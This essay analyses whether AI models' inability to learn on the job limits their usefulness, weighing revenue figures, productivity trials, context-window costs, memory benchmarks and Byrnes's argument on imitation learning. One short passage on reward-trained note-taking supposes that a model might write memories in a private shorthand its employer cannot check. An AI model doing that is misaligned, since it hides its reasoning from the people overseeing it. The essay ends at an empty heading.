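Patel bases this on his own past mistakes. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he says, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. People once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples, or reasoning would be enough for AGI. He thinks models now have all three, yet companies still employ people. Learning on the job could also turn out not to be enough.

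This argument is unusual coming from Patel, given his focus on learning, and it counts against his earlier forecast of a discontinuity. But he infers it from a short history and doesn't say what X, Y and Z are. The revenue forecast won't test it well either, because at the rate Anthropic has been growing, the industry could earn hundreds of billions before 2030 without much progress on continual learning.

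Patel notes that white-collar work has what economists call O-ring dynamics, meaning that one bad part can ruin the whole. The name comes from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job requires four abilities. A model learns what it needs to know about the company 60% of the time, and gets each of the other three right 80% of the time. It then does the whole job properly about 31% of the time. If developers raise learning to 95%, the total rises to 49%, which is still too low to leave the model unsupervised. If the other three were at 98%, the same improvement in learning would raise the total from 56% to 89%.

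Other weaknesses can therefore make progress on learning disappointing at first. But they may only delay the jump until developers fix the last weakness, which could be learning itself.

Bouchard raises the separate possibility that a model might learn continually but far too slowly. A model that learned 2,500 times more slowly than a person (a figure Bouchard uses only for illustration) wouldn't amount to AGI. It would need more than 200 years to learn what Ana learned in her first month at the support desk. It could still be useful for what it knew at release, but its ability to learn would add almost nothing.

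Pooling lessons across copies could make up for an AI's slow learning, depending on how well the pooling works. If copies combined their lessons perfectly, 2,500 of them could learn as much in a month as Ana does. If the time needed were inversely proportional to the number of copies raised to the power of 0.5, matching her would take about 6 million copies. With a power of 0.2, it would take about 100,000 trillion.

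## Whether the lack of learning is what holds back adoption

Patel thinks AI has earned little outside programming because models can't learn a job. If he's right, its value should be concentrated in work where the context is already written down, since a model can read what it would otherwise have to learn. People who know their work well should gain least from AI, because they already have the knowledge it lacks. AI companies' revenue should also level off far below the wages of the workers their models can't replace.

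Amodei's and Greenblatt's arguments imply instead that each better model should earn more, in more occupations and from more experienced users, even though its weights stay fixed after release. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

### Revenue against wages

Patel said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller than knowledge workers' wages, or about one ten-thousandth of them. He gave those wages only as tens of trillions of dollars. Two months later, he told Amodei that people earn upwards of $50 trillion, apparently counting work of every kind. One ten-thousandth would be $2 billion if wages were $20 trillion, and $5 billion if they were $50 trillion.

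Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which drew on the company's share-offering prospectus. Patel's figure was therefore about right as a comparison of one company's annual revenue with everybody's wages, but too low for the whole industry when he wrote.

A rough estimate for the two largest sellers shows this. Mint reports that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. That implies about $2.6 billion for the same months of 2025, which leaves $2 billion of that year's revenue for the last quarter. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That was nearly three times the figure for the third quarter of 2025, which must have been around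 $3.4 billion. Multiplying the sum of the two 2025 quarters by four gives about $22 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of $20 trillion.

Both companies have grown a great deal since. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion by 31 October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

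| Revenue | Per year | Gap to $20 trillion | Gap to $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4,400 times (3.6 orders) | 10,900 times (4.0 orders) |
| Both companies, late 2025 (estimate, unaudited) | $22 billion | 900 times (3.0 orders) | 2,300 times (3.4 orders) |
| Both, third quarter of 2026 times four (unaudited) | $108 billion | 185 times (2.3 orders) | 460 times (2.7 orders) |
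| Both, latest annualised revenue (unaudited) | $131 billion | 150 times (2.2 orders) | 380 times (2.6 orders) |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Auditors must check the annual accounts in an American prospectus, but companies normally publish quarterly figures unaudited. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic also warns that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no outside party has verified them. OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from an unnamed person, and the company declined to comment on it.

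Annualised revenue can also mislead on its own. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from $1 billion to $9–10 billion in 2025. The company took in about half of that $9–10 billion during the year, so he was probably giving its annualised revenue by December.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. The Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Cloud companies brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If we assume, for scale, that they kept a fifth of that, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its figure by about 10%. That matters when comparing the two companies, but it barely affects a gap of more than a hundredfold.

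The gap has shrunk by a factor of six in about a year, while the models' weights stayed fixed between releases. One more doubling would reach the hundreds of billions a year that Patel forecast for 2030 with better continual learning.

It is less clear whether revenue has begun to level off. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, a rate that would still multiply it more than fourfold in a year. In October the company's annualised revenue rose by another $10 billion, or 14%, which is about the same pace as in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue, however, did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

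Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. If Patel is right, this would happen once programmers had bought all the help they could use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives more ordinary reasons for slower growth in the third quarter: users disliked several Claude models in a row, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, data retention rules put some customers off Claude Fable, and some people think summer is a weak season. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figures show that it at least stopped slowing.

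OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is harder to explain away, but use can grow while revenue stays flat if prices fall. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that customers pay about 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5. A customer who switched and spent the same amount would get about 1.67 times as many tasks done. Some customers may also have reached the limit of what they can pay. Khaleej Times cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year, as AI costs exceed their budgets.

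The wage bill is a doubtful benchmark for AI revenue in any case, because employers would expect a model to cost less than a person. In the earlier example, a model costs $10,000 a year and an employee $60,000. If models did all knowledge work at that price, AI revenue would be about $3.3 trillion, a sixth of the $20 trillion wage bill. At the same ratio, today's $131 billion in revenue would pay for work worth $786 billion in wages, or about 4% of the total. That estimate is generous, because much of the revenue pays for work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

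Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs since April 2026. Those costs exclude pay in shares, and Claude's list price is higher than what it costs Anthropic to run. Even so, the lack of on-the-job learning did not keep the use of AI far below the wage bill at this one company. Anthropic also kept hiring as Claude's role grew, and its staff increased more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

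### Where customers spend the money

Other customers' spending fits Patel's argument better. In the third quarter of 2026, people with a Claude Enterprise account who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is roughly $18,000 a year, or 30% of a $60,000 salary. An office worker who doesn't use Claude Code would spend at most $900 a year, which is closer to the price of a software subscription.

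The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because it compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of the others. It also measures how much computing people use rather than the value to their employers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, and an agent that spends hours writing and testing code costs far more than a chat about a memo.

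Claude Code also had a head start. Anthropic released a preview of it in February 2025 but didn't preview Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, until January 2026. According to Rijo, the company claims that Cowork spread faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its release. If office workers' AI bills catch up with programmers' over the next year while the models still can't learn on the job, unwritten context will not have been the main obstacle.

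Besides its written records, programming has tests that catch errors, tasks that a developer can repeat thousands of times, and changes that are easy to undo. Any of these could have made it the first big market for AI.

Other occupations could help to separate these explanations. An insurance claim comes with detailed written records, but no program can check whether the decision was fair. Someone who books trips for an executive gets immediate feedback on each booking, but the executive has probably never written her preferences down. If models brought in a lot of revenue from insurance claims and little from executive travel, that would support Patel's explanation. Anthropic's accounts don't show this, because they divide revenue into usage charges and subscriptions rather than by occupation.

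Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 over the same period. Companies would probably not have increased their spending this much if they had found the models useless without months of on-the-job experience. But the retention figure excludes individual subscribers, and it could reflect more programmers at each company using the same tool.

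### People who already know the work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support agents fits the prediction that experts gain least from AI. The AI software helped the newest and least skilled agents most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The software was trained on top performers' chats, so it passed some of their experience on to beginners, which is a slightly different reason from the one Patel gives.

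*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial from early 2025 that tested the prediction more directly. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

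The developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and some said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Both findings support Patel's argument. But the developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and checking and discarding bad code would have slowed them down even if the AI had complete information about the project. A bad suggestion can result from missing knowledge of the project or from an ordinary mistake, and the trial couldn't establish how often each was the cause.

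METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

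The ranges are wide, so neither group's gain is certain. Still, people who know their code very well most likely went from losing time to saving some within about a year. The models they used had improved but still couldn't learn on the job. If the models' lack of experience had been the main cause of the slowdown in the first trial, better models should have made less difference.

Saving time on a task may not lead to more finished work, though. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei where the renaissance of software was. People were starting many projects with Claude Code, but Patel couldn't see the new features. Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

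Taken at face value, the largest of those increases means 2.8 times as much coding activity for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before. Patel could say that models produce code easily but lack what people learn over years about the needs of a particular product's users. But people also have to review the code, agree on what to release and persuade somebody to install it. If reviewers were already busy, even a model with a perfect memory of the company would leave them with a longer queue of code to review.

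Anthropic's figures on code have the same weakness. The company reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code went into use without human changes. Patel made a similar objection to Amodei, arguing that a count of lines doesn't measure productivity because compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs.

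### Whole projects and the reasons agents fail

Freelancers often start with only a brief and some files, so their projects can test AI agents on work that requires little of what an employee learns at a company. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations and architectural drawings, and asked people to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, but that result is too old to show what agents can do now.

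Evaluators who looked at why projects failed found poor quality in about 46% of the cases they examined, missing or incomplete work in 36%, damaged or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between drawings, in 15%. Some projects failed in more than one way. Knowing the client better wouldn't prevent a corrupted video file. The freelancers also worked from the same briefs as the agents, although they may have been able to ask questions, so months of experience with the client can't explain much of the difference between them.

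These projects required little of the workplace knowledge that Patel's argument is about. The agents may have done poor work because they lacked the freelancers' years of practice in their trade, but a developer can teach agents a trade before release.

Office tasks gave a very different result. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work and supplied the necessary files. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the cases. By December 2025, OpenAI claimed a rate of about 71% for GPT-5.2.

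These scores support Patel's argument more than the freelance projects do. If a model can match an expert when given all the context, but an ordinary office user spends less than $75 a month on it, then a lack of skill at self-contained tasks is probably not the main obstacle to adoption. GPT-5 also did worse when OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, leaving out where to find information and how to approach the task, though an employee of six months could often work from the shorter version.

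Even so, if a model does worse than the expert in three cases out of ten, the employer has to find out which three. Someone has to read all ten, and that alone could keep spending low. According to Rijo, Anthropic's prospectus lists reasons a business might hold back, including confident false answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models that customers have built their work around. Companies write such lists to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list can't show which reason matters most, but false answers are a reliability problem.

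Unreliability and a lack of learning also make each other worse. A reader who replied to Patel's December essay observed that people learning calculus mostly get confused in the same few places, so a teacher can warn them in advance. A model makes different mistakes at different times, which makes it hard to correct, because a manager who has fixed one error can't be sure it was the one that mattered. And a model that can't keep corrections will go on making even its predictable mistakes.

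### Separating the two causes

A controlled trial could show how much each cause matters. Suppose twenty companies like Ana's each put two copies of the same agent on their support desks for six months, with the same instructions, documents and tools. One copy starts every conversation fresh, while the other keeps what it has learned from earlier conversations and corrections. The companies assign each customer to a copy at random, and the judges who score the results don't know which copy produced them.

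The number of companies matters as much as the number of chats. If the true success rates were 60% and 70%, about 360 chats for each copy, slightly more than Ana handles in a month, would normally be enough to detect the difference. But all of a copy's chats depend on the same accumulated lessons, and a bad lesson in the first week could spoil hundreds of them. The result of a trial at a single desk might therefore only reflect luck in what one copy learned.

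To measure unreliability, the researchers would also set aside 100 difficult cases and run the fresh agent ten times on each. Suppose it solves 50 cases every time, solves each of another 20 in five runs out of ten, and always fails the other 30. Its average is 60%. Solving the 20 inconsistent cases every time would add 10 points. Suppose also that after six months the experienced copy reliably solves 20 of the 30 cases that the fresh agent always failed. Lack of experience then accounts for another 20 points of the shortfall, and something else, such as a lack of skill, accounts for the last 10.

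In this invented example, the lack of learning is the larger problem, but fixing it alone would raise the average only to 80%, and fixing unreliability alone would raise it to 70%. An employer who needs 90% before going without a human checker would hire the agent only after developers had fixed both. Until then, the employer could correctly give either problem as the reason for not hiring it.

The experienced copy might also become steadier on the 20 uneven cases, in which case the two causes would overlap. Or it might improve only because it had more text to work with. A third copy could control for that by receiving lessons from another company's desk. If the third copy did as well as the experienced one, the gain would have come from general practice, which a developer could supply to everyone before release. That would weaken Patel's point about company-specific context.

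A fourth copy could start with a thorough briefing from Ana, the desk's best agent. If it matched the experienced copy on its first day, Amodei would be right that reading can replace months of practice in this job. If it fell well short, the difference would measure how much Ana knows but can't write down.

Tablan and colleagues compared the first two kinds of agent at their simulated bank, but not on new customers. A real trial would also be limited, because its result would depend on how the experienced copy stored its lessons. If that copy did no better than the fresh one, the cause might be a poor method of learning, and a better method could still make the agent worth hiring.

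## Whether long contexts and written memory can take its place

A company can give a frozen model six months of experience by putting the whole record of those months into the context window, but this gets expensive quickly. The other way is to keep notes and show the model the ones that seem relevant. This is cheap, but somebody, or the model itself, has to work out what is worth writing down.

### Six months of work as text

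Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 125 working days would get through

250 × 60 × 8 × 125 = 15,000,000 words

That is about 20 million tokens, at four tokens to every three words, enough to fill 20 windows of a million tokens, the size of Muse Ember's. One window holds just over six days of this reading, which fits Amodei's remark to Patel that a million tokens "can be days of human learning".

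Few people read all day, so the figure is too high for many jobs. Ana's 290 chats a month, at 2,000 tokens each, come to only 3.5 million tokens in six months. The figure is far too low for a video editor, because most of what an editor takes in isn't text. Assuming for illustration that a screenshot takes up 1,000 tokens, saving one of the editor's screen every ten seconds would produce 360 million tokens in six months.

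Context windows have grown unevenly. Patel told Amodei that they reached 128,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range for a couple of years. At the average pace since 2020, about one doubling every eight months, windows would reach 20 million tokens in about three years and 360 million in nearly six.

### What it costs to keep everything in view

Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem, and part of that problem is storing what engineers call the key-value cache. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key works like a label that helps later tokens find this one, and the value holds the information they take from it. To write the next token, the model compares its current position with all the earlier keys and draws most heavily on the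 values whose keys match best. New text doesn't change the keys and values of the text before it, so the software saves them instead of calculating them again. This saved record is the cache, and it grows with every token:

size = 2 × layers × numbers in each key × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the software saves both a key and a value. Suppose a large model has 80 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each key and each value, and uses two bytes per number. Each token then takes up 327,680 bytes. Twenty million tokens take up about 6.6 terabytes, although the text itself would fit into about 90 megabytes.

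| Record | Tokens | Windows of a million tokens | Cache in the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full window | 1 million | 1 | 0.33 terabytes |
| Ana's chats, six months | 3.5 million | 3.5 | 1.1 terabytes |
| Reading all day, six months | 20 million | 20 | 6.6 terabytes |
| Screen pictures, six months | 360 million | 360 | 118 terabytes |

If each chip had 300 gigabytes of memory, the cache for 20 million tokens would fill 22 chips. Thousands of customers can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache for their history. A developer running a thousand AI workers at once, each with a cache this size, would need 22,000 chips just to hold the caches.

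The customer would see this in the price. Suppose the developer charges 50 cents for every million tokens of saved context that the model uses in a reply. With 20 million tokens, each reply costs $10. Ana handles about 13 chats a day, so if each takes ten replies, the model costs $1,300 a day, compared with about $240 for an employee on $60,000 a year. Using only the 3.5 million tokens of Ana's own chats would reduce the model's daily cost to about $230, and using 5,000 tokens of notes instead would reduce it to 33 cents.

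Patel wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job that a cache which keeps growing as the model learns from more users is "just not scalable". These calculations support him to the extent that today's designs resemble the invented model, but they don't establish a permanent limit. A design that stored a tenth as much for each token would need three chips instead of 22, and developers can move idle caches to cheaper storage if customers will accept a delay. If the price per token also fell to a tenth, a full six months of reading would cost $130 a day, or about half the employee's pay.

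### Old information and recent information

A model may also fail to use text that fits in its window. Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse at taking in the full context when it is much longer than 128,000 tokens. Amodei attributed this to training on shorter texts. Neither said how large the decline is, but even a small one matters in a job that draws on many facts. If a task depends on ten facts scattered through six months of records, and the model picks up each of them 95% of the time, it gets all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it gets all ten about 90% of the time.

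Length isn't the only cause. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models on series of related problems and found that they relied too much on recent episodes, even with the whole history in the window. Parth Asawa described one case in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a talk about the benchmark. A model forecasting a company's sales over several years learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it, and then learned that the new one was too low. A person would probably have tried something in between, but the model went straight back to a forecast that was too high, and a window of 100 million tokens wouldn't have prevented that.

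### How written memory works

Written memory avoids most of the cost because the model reads only a small part of the record. At Ana's support desk it might work like this:

1. The software records each chat, along with any correction from the manager.
2. A model reads the record and writes a short lesson, such as "ask which version the customer has before troubleshooting time tracking".
3. When a new chat begins, the software searches the saved lessons and puts the closest matches into the context window.
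4. If a lesson turns out to be wrong or out of date, the model or a person corrects it.

Systems differ mainly in what carries out the second and third steps. Asawa and colleagues tried three of them. The simplest was a notepad, which the model rewrote as it worked and saw again at the start of each step. Mem0 automatically picked out things worth remembering and showed the model the ten that seemed most relevant. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) kept a playbook of lessons and updated it after every problem.

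Commercial agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already come with set procedures for saving memories and skills, and the agent has some freedom to choose what to keep, according to *Continual Learning Exam*. Codex and Claude Code also shorten long conversations automatically. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use, while changing a model's weights after release is still a subject of research.

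The fourth step causes more trouble than one might expect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, reports that notes a model keeps condensing and rewriting help at first, then help less, and eventually make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory. The damage came from the amount of rewriting rather than any single bad note.

This is less surprising given how small losses compound. Suppose each rewrite preserves 98% of the useful details. If the model rewrites its notes once a week, 59% of the original details remain after six months. If it rewrites them every working day, only 8% remain. A single rewrite can also lose an important detail, as in Patel's coding sessions, where a summary dropped the reason for an improvement and the model then undid the improvement. Keeping the original records and correcting individual notes instead of rewriting everything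 would guard against this, but the collection would grow and become harder to search.

Models might also get better at keeping notes if developers trained them to do it, as they already do extensively for coding and mathematics. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes rewarding a model for writing memories that turn out to be useful later, with a penalty for length so that the notes don't outgrow the context window.

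Suppose the reward is the percentage of later tasks that the model gets right, minus one point for every thousand tokens of notes. Without notes, the model gets 60% right and scores 60. A 5,000-token note that raises its success to 70% scores 65, so training encourages notes like that. A 20,000-token note that raises it to 72% scores only 52. The same model writes and reads the notes, so training would improve both skills. It might also lead the model to write in a dense private shorthand that its employer can't check. The post's author had not tried any of this.

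### Tests over a series of tasks

An agent that does better on its fiftieth task than on its first hasn't necessarily learned anything, since the fiftieth may have been easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing the agent with a copy that loses its memory before each task. The difference is

ΔP = P(with memory) − P(after a reset)

where P is performance on the same task. Two further comparisons help to explain a gain. If an agent with the full history in its window does just as well, the memory system added nothing beyond more text. If an agent with a fixed collection of documents does just as well, the agent didn't need to gather experience. Tablan and colleagues made the comparison with fixed documents at their simulated bank, and Asawa and colleagues made the other two.

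In one of the six series in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 lookups per question and scores higher the fewer it makes. An agent that learns how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other series involve software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

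Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its experience and once with a reset before every problem. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the experience had delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score after resets) ÷ (best possible score − score after resets)

For example, an agent that saves 40% of its lookups after resets and 55% with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

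| System | Model | Gain (95% range) | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% (± 3.6) | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (± 5.7) | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% (± 3.4) | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
| Full history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
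| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% (± 3.0) | $13.30 |
| Full history in the window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% (± 3.8) | $15.20 |

Every system in the table improved with experience, so frozen models can learn something from a series of tasks. But the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than purpose-built memory systems, but this is too broad. The full history did better than ACE, and better than the notepad with Claude Sonnet. However, Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini, though the ranges overlap.

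The test also favours the full history, because each series has only tens of problems and most of the record fits in the context window. Six months of work often wouldn't fit. Asawa acknowledges that the series were of medium length and plans longer ones.

When the conditions of a series changed, as with the reorganised database, Claude Sonnet with the notepad was best at carrying over what still applied. The full history was among the quickest methods to adapt, but with GPT-5.4 almost none of its benefit survived the change. An employee needs both to retain what still applies and to adapt quickly. Over a long job, where conditions change many times, notes might do better than they do in the table.

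Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. With the full history, Claude Sonnet clearly improved at sales forecasts and at mapping radio signals, but hardly at all at poker, disease studies or working in a codebase. The codebase result is hard to interpret. The model may have been able to read what it needed from the files every time, as Amodei would expect, leaving little to learn from experience. Or it may have missed something it could have learned. Notes could also fail. In the disease studies, one agent looked at the definitions it needed in its notepad but decided that they belonged to a different study.

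These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer ones in October, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ladders of five professional assignments. In one ladder, the agent maintains an older chip design. It lists the fixes in newer versions, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security, and writes up the faults for customers who have bought the chips. The agents kept their notes from one ladder to the next.

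The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments, even with some feedback and a second attempt when it failed. It finished only 28 of the 120 ladders. An agent that fails one assignment never gets to try the next, so these low totals don't show that it failed to build on its experience. Counting only the assignments it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first, 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Its pass rate fell after the first assignment but didn't decline steadily after that. The ladders on which it reached the later assignments were probably the easier ones, so these rates don't prove that experience helped either.

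The marking is also strict, because the agent must meet every requirement of an assignment, and there are about 27 on average. An agent that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments. The low scores therefore reflect occasional mistakes as well as any failure to learn.

The exam didn't include a version of the agent whose memory was erased between ladders, so its results don't measure how much the notes contributed. Scores did depend heavily on the software around the model. Given a second attempt, six models passed an average of 28.17% of the assignments in the agent program Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in another, OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than memory, but the gap suggests that developers can still get much more out of frozen models.

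### Skill that nobody writes down

A note can't hold a rule that nobody can state, such as how Ana tells which customers want an apology first. Patel makes the related point that people compress their working experience instead of keeping a complete record of it, and he thinks this compression helps them apply an old lesson to a new case. He compares a model's context to the memory of the rare people who can recite random tables of numbers years later, and he doesn't think such recall amounts to understanding a job.

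A company can also store experience as cases instead of rules. *Continual Learning Exam* describes an old method called case-based reasoning, in which a system finds similar past cases, adapts what worked, and saves the result for next time. If the company keeps Ana's chats, a model might infer from them that a certain kind of message calls for an apology, although neither Ana nor the manager said so. A model picked up Patel's style from his rewritten paragraph in the same way.

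Choosing the cases is harder. After six months there would be about 1,740 chats, and a search for ones resembling a new payroll complaint would probably return other payroll complaints. The useful examples might be chats about printers or passwords in which the customer was just as upset. To find those, the software would already have to give mood more weight than subject in cases like this, which is part of what Ana learned to do. Keeping all 1,740 chats in the window avoids the search but has the drawback already described.

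Some of what Ana knows was never in the chats. She may have heard from a colleague at lunch that one customer is about to change suppliers, or noticed that the manager sighs when refunds come up. Companies can record more than they do now, though employees may object to having their casual conversations transcribed.

### Whether a model can learn how to learn by imitation

Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quoted on immigrants, raises a more fundamental objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Language models get much of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Byrnes thinks that in practice they can't also learn by imitation how to keep learning, as people do throughout their lives.

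Byrnes imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, changing its weights throughout. A second program learns to imitate the first by watching it, and then developers freeze the second program's weights. To go on imitating the first program, the second would have to work out inside its context window what the changes to the first program's weights would have done. He argues that the only practical way to find out is to make the changes, which would mean running the learning method itself rather than imitating it.

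Another of Byrnes's thought experiments concerns understanding. Suppose a developer trained a model only on text from before anyone had invented linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that went beyond the books. The ideas in linear algebra are so connected that a sentence about one means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the others. A student can come to understand pages that made no sense to her weeks earlier because her brain changes as she studies, but a frozen model's weights stay the same however much it reads.

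He isn't persuaded that the model could get around this by writing notes to itself. He argues that notes are just more text in the context window, and that a model that can't understand the textbook won't understand its own notes on it either.

One commenter disputed this. A model produces each token by passing information up through its layers, and nothing can travel back down during that pass. But the token it writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. A model that had half understood matrices could write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and the cache for that explanation would hold the idea in a form that later steps could use. The cache would then serve the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that worked, and the model could try another whenever one failed. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at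 this, but thought more training might be enough.

Another commenter attributed the limit to the design of the models rather than to imitation. Learning is a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. In a single pass, a model can carry out only about as many of these steps as it has layers, however long its context window is. With 80 layers, that is about 80 steps, far short of a million. Writing tokens lets the model take more steps, but it has to reduce the result of each pass to a single token before it can start again from the first layer. Some designs would let the first layer read what the last layer had just computed, which might remove the bottleneck.

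The argument has had little direct testing. A commenter offered as a counterexample *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a program trained on records of another program's learning seemed to learn faster than its teacher. Byrnes answered that the trained program had probably seen the teacher's later, better play in its training data. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent, and then wins in five minutes, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. The commenter conceded the point for that result. Byrnes suggested a fairer test would cut off the records while the teacher is still improving and check whether the imitator surpasses everything it was shown.

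Researchers could also run the thought experiment about linear algebra, though training a large model on carefully filtered text would be expensive. The closest real example is Gemini 1.5 Pro learning a language from a dictionary and a grammar. But a grammar describes a new language using ideas, such as verbs and plurals, that the model already had in its weights, so Byrnes could accept the result without changing his view.

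Most jobs are more like the grammar than like linear algebra. Ana learned how familiar things, such as software versions, payroll reports and annoyed customers, fit together at one company, and Byrnes's argument gives little reason to think that a model couldn't pick that up by reading. The argument is stronger for companies with very unusual systems. Byrnes says that models tend to fail in private codebases, which are full of connected oddities that appear nowhere on the internet.

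This argument is strongest against Amodei's country of geniuses, which would have to invent new fields and then build on them for years. Byrnes doesn't believe that frozen models could do this, even with very long context windows and the equivalent of a century of work. He noted that mathematicians had not yet seen models come up with useful new concepts. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November would be evidence against his view if it relied on ideas that Claude developed as it worked. But Claude had a human collaborator, and a proof can also come from combining known ideas in a new way.

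### If the notes became unnecessary

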